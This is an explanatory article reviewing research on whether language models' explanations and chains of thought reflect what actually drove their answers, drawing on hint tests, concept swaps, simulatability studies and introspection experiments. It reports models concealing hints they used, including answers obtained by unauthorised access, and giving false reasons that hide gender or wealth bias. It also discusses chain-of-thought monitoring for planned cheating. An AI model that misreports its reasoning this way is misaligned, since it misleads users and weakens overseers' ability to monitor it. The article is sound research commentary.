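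Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The procedure was:

1. Ask each model 498 questions without a hint and record the answers.
2. Choose one wrong option per question and ask again with a hint that points to it. There were six types of hint, which brought the total to 41,832 runs.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option.
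4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. For these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second classifier searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to three other judges. The table shows the rates for the five text hints.

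| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

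The two classifiers also rank the hints differently. The professor hint has the second-lowest acknowledgment rate under one and the highest under the other, probably because a model can mention the professor and then justify the answer on different grounds. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but a judge that checks whether the answer depends on the hint may not. Young's conclusion that models acknowledge social pressure least often therefore relies on Sonnet's judgements.

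The rates also depend on the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The third step also lacks a control in which an irrelevant sentence replaces the hint. Some models may have switched answers because the wording changed and picked the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

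A cruder keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence further. The models may also have left out the hint because the prompt asked for exactly one option. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

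*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, and one of those arguments might then produce the answer. The written argument would be a real cause of the answer, even though the explanation would be incomplete without the professor's opinion.

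This is a fair objection to calling a chain of thought false whenever it leaves out the hint. But the omission matters a great deal to someone who asks why the model chose B rather than A, because without the hint the model would have chosen A and would probably never have produced the argument for B.

### Changing one concept in the question

Hints are artificial, and most questions don't contain any. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations mention influences already in a question. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

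Their method compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect (CE) measures how much the model's answers shift when another language model rewrites the question with that concept changed:

CE = average over the changed versions of Σ P(y | changed) × log [ P(y | changed) / P(y | original) ]

The sum is over the possible answers y. It is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is 0 if the change doesn't affect how often the model gives each answer. For the swap of genders it is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, across the original and changed questions, that present the concept as an influence. For gender, the EE is 0.

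The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across a question's concepts. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter most. Because a question contains only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information from all questions in a set. They took 30 questions from each of two sets and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

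| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain. The individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But the men's tasks had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, while their wealth, which the explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the details about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help with measurements.

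Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanation hid a safety measure, because training discourages models from making judgements about social groups. That seems likely. The refusal was probably the better answer, but the model gave the wrong reason for it. In a medical example, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32).

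The score can be misleading. On the bake-sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was almost no difference between them for the explanations to reflect. Claude still scored 0.45 (−0.18 to 1.00), presumably largely because of the pooling. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, and the model that rewrote the questions sometimes made mistakes.

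Researchers can also check a self-explanation by having the model make a testable claim about itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested whether models behaved consistently with their claims about counterfactuals, important words and redactions. Consistency depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task, so they advise against trusting self-explanations in general.

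### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking a different question. They wanted to know whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a related case, a property called simulatability. A predictor, itself a language model, sees a question, the answer and a similar question. It predicts the answer to the similar question once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

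NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so NSG is 0.3. A negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most a few features. The explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37% when averaged over five predictors. Results were similar when predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

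But about 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the related case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

Prediction is a weaker test of causes than it looks, because the related questions in most of these datasets came from real records, which keep the cases realistic but also preserve the correlations between features. Suppose someone predicting the lender's decisions on the 1,000 applicants would be right half the time by guessing. The false explanation that the model rejects people without a steady job would raise their accuracy to 90%, an NSG of 0.8.

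Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the result could also arise if a model that gives a lot of weight to age, for example, tends to write about age too, without having inspected how it reached this particular answer.

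The predictors in that study were all language models, which may read explanations differently from people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also compares predictions made with and without an explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human participants.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test around unplanned behaviour. Their software searches for surprising responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes those responses. In one case, a short program defined randomNum(max, min), which returned a whole number from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

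The researchers then gave a predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. None of these tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the relation between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Like a successful probe, a list of what is active inside a model may therefore not show what caused the behaviour.

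### Training a model to explain itself

If models give poor explanations because nobody trained them to give accurate ones, training might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed a hint from a target model's prompt or replaced one of the model's activations, and recorded the effect on its output. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these effects. In the table, a prediction counts as correct only if it is right about both whether the output changes and what it becomes. The target was always Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

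| Model making the prediction | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although removing it changed the answer in about half the cases. Training greatly improved the predictions, and the trained copy did better than a different model with the same training. Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access.

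A third task suggests that the advantage comes from similarity to the target model. The models described which inputs activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which isn't a significant difference. Models whose activations resembled the target's tended to do best. Training also changes the copy but not the target, so the copy isn't quite explaining itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

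Unlike Haiku's account of addition, these explanations are causal, because the correct answers in the hint and activation tasks came from interventions. But someone has to decide what to ask about. A loan applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her could ask what would happen without it, but she wouldn't find out about an influence she hadn't thought of.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to train for both. They showed a model its own conversation and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. The skill carried over to new investigations, to prompts from another source and to the hint test, which was not used in training. Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour produced weaker, mixed results. They also cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on more general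 questions, which is a good reason not to assume that a model that does well on hint tests can explain its behaviour in general.

### Asking a model about a planted thought

Training on the results of experiments could teach a model to predict its behaviour without consulting its internal state at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether Anthropic's Claude models can report what is happening inside them. The main experiment had four steps:

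1. Record the model's activations for a prompt about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the pattern to one layer's activations while the model processes the question and replies. In control trials, add nothing.
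4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought and identifies the concept. It must report the thought before mentioning the word.

The last condition matters because the injected pattern makes the model more likely to write the word. If the model wrote "dust" first, it could infer from the odd word in its own text that a pattern had been injected, as any reader could.

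At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything. Injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions didn't make the model more likely to answer yes, so the patterns weren't simply making it more agreeable. The model still succeeded in about 18% of trials when a revised prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, which counts against the idea that it claimed a detection just to mention the word.

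If half of all trials contained an injection, these rates would make a "yes" very reliable but a "no" nearly useless. In every 100 trials, the model would miss about 40 injections and correctly deny 50, so only 56% of its denials would be right. Even with no false alarms in 100 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, which would make a "yes" less reliable too. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

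The result also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. The successful replies also described how the thought felt, but Lindsey could not verify these descriptions and thinks they may be embellishment. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told models in advance that half the trials would be controls.

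Lindsey requires a genuine self-report to be accurate, to depend causally on the internal state it describes, to do so through a route inside the model, and to draw on an internal representation *of* that state. The experiments' controls make a good case that some reports meet the first three conditions, though the evidence for the fourth is only indirect. But reporting that the concept of dust is present is much easier than reporting why the model gave one answer rather than another. To explain its addition correctly, Haiku would have needed to identify several states and how they combined.

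### What developers claim

Research from developers in 2026 describes models' written reasoning and self-reports as useful but unreliable. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, calls models' introspective ability highly unreliable and says that failures remain the norm. Karvonen and colleagues, several of them also at Anthropic, ran their software on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

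Written reasoning can be worth reading even if it isn't a complete explanation. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that such reasoning can help people monitor a model as long as it correlates with behaviour that matters for safety. An explicit plan to cheat in a chain of thought is a good warning, whatever else the chain of thought omits. But the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the model won't cheat, especially if training has taught it to exploit hints without mentioning them.

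### Do people do any better?

People also misreport their reasons, often sincerely, as the Warwick article pointed out. If we accept their explanations anyway, it may seem unfair to expect more of a language model. Zerilli gives some support to this view by arguing that machines should normally meet the same standard as the people they replace.

The comparison is a good reason not to demand a perfect record of every influence, but it doesn't make a false explanation true. Suppose a manager hiring nurses kept choosing whichever candidate was a woman and always cited her skills. A rejected man could reasonably complain even if the manager sincerely believed the explanation. An investigator would compare the manager's decisions and give the stated reasons limited weight.

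People can also explain their reasoning accurately in some of the cases where Haiku failed. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 and subtracting 1 can usually describe those steps, because they are deliberate. Human errors like Haiku's are more likely to involve influences that people don't notice, such as the order in which they met the candidates.

A model's explanations are also much easier to check than a person's. Researchers can give a model the same hiring decision 100 times, with no memory of the earlier ones and the candidates' genders swapped in half of them, which is impossible with a human manager. Matton and colleagues did essentially this with GPT-3.5, without needing access to its weights.
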